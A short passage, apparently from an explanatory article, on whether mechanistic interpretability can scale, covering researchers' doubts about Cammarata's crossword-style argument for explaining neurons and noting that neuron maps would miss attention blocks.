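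Other researchers doubt how much the essay changes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Both commented before Goodfire and Anthropic published their experiments, which address Potts's complaint about evidence better than Hilton's about scale.

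In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to explain with scale. He argues that every explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, and that larger models have more specialised neurons that are easier to recognise. He thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to extract one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms that nobody has named. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea "highly speculative".

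Even a complete map of neurons would omit the attention blocks, where the decisive step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers to harmful questions happened. Descriptions of neurons alone would therefore not have explained why the model picked the wrong option.
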